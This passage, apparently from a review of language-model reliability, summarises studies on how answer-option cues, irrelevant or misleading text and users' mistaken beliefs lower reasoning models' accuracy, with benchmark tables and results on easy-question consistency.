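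A stronger test is to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen, and the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. The cue described in the model's steps did affect its answer in this case, but the researchers report it as an illustration, not a systematic test.

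### Irrelevant and misleading text

Contextual entrainment makes words in a prompt more likely to appear in the answer. A reasoning model has more opportunity to identify and discard these words, but also more opportunity to repeat them in its steps, which become part of the text it is continuing. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting text to 11 benchmarks and tested seven reasoning models. The distracting text was a random document, an unrelated chat history or a "hard negative", which is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

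The table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the 11 benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing stored knowledge.

| Model | No distractor (%) | Random document (%) | Chat history (%) | Hard negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
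| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 71.0 | 51.6 | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 66.7 | 39.9 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 30.0 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 27.4 |

Every distractor lowered every model's score. But the hard negatives caused the largest drop for only three of the seven models, so a misleading resemblance to the question can't be the main cause of these drops. The smallest DeepSeek model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it sometimes failed to give a usable answer.

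Hard negatives did much more harm when a model had to find its answer in supplied documents. On one such benchmark, MultihopRAG, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% with a hard negative but only to 81.0% with a random document. In these tasks, the misleading passage competes directly with the evidence, much as a highly ranked wrong answer did in the misprime experiments.

Lee and colleagues report that models' harmonic mean score across all 11 benchmarks fell by 7.6% to 80.6% in relative terms. A single very low score can pull down a harmonic mean. The small DeepSeek model had the largest drop, 80.6%, and its score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with hard negatives, the drop was 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary average.

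The study also finds that accuracy falls as models write longer reasoning in the presence of distractors. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to build on the distracting text. But models tend to write more about questions that are hard for them, so the link between length and errors alone doesn't show that the extra steps caused the errors. Scores from reasoning models alone also don't show whether reasoning makes a model easier or harder to distract.

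The three Chinese models allow that comparison for one kind of misleading text, a user's mistaken belief. Stating the belief raised Qwen's rate of wrong answers by 6.2 points without reasoning and 12.1 points with it, DeepSeek's by 1.1 and 7.0, and Doubao's by 9.1 and 10.0. With reasoning on, correct answers fell by 5.2 points for Qwen and 1.9 for DeepSeek, and hardly changed for Doubao, so much of the rise in wrong answers matched a fall in uncertain ones. The user's belief seems to have misled the models most where they had no firm answer of their own.

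Training can reduce the effect of distractors. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards for correct answers, which raised its average score with hard negatives from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information in its written steps raised the score to 33.4. Some of this improvement may come from better general problem-solving, because the model's score on a mathematics contest nearly doubled in the same setting.

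### Easy questions and consistent answers

By late 2026, the best models rarely made mistakes on elementary questions, but their mistakes were still unpredictable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions of a task. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly in one try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if a model got all four versions right on repeated attempts. The best of them scored 92.4% on this measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

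To pass a family, a model must answer all four versions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 times in total. If it had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were independent, it would pass only 61% of the families (0.97^16). The actual average is much higher, which suggests that errors cluster in particular families and that the models have specific weaknesses as well as occasional lapses. Kelly and colleagues built the families from prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so these rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

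Few of these failures involve stored facts, because the prompts require no specialist knowledge. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common visual errors concern position or direction (31%) and counting objects (23%).

Two of the exam's categories, together 15% of its prompts, come closest to testing for the shortcuts found in knowledge tests. One has 32 prompts in which a model must manipulate symbols by a rule and ignore what they mean. The other has 52 prompts in which it must follow instructions to suppress the output it would naturally produce, as in Memo Trap. Errors outside visual perception account for 27% of all errors, but these also include mistakes in arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, so errors caused by familiar wording must be a smaller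 share.

Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. A model can check its draft against a written instruction and correct mistakes, but if it has misread the picture, further steps may build on the wrong count.
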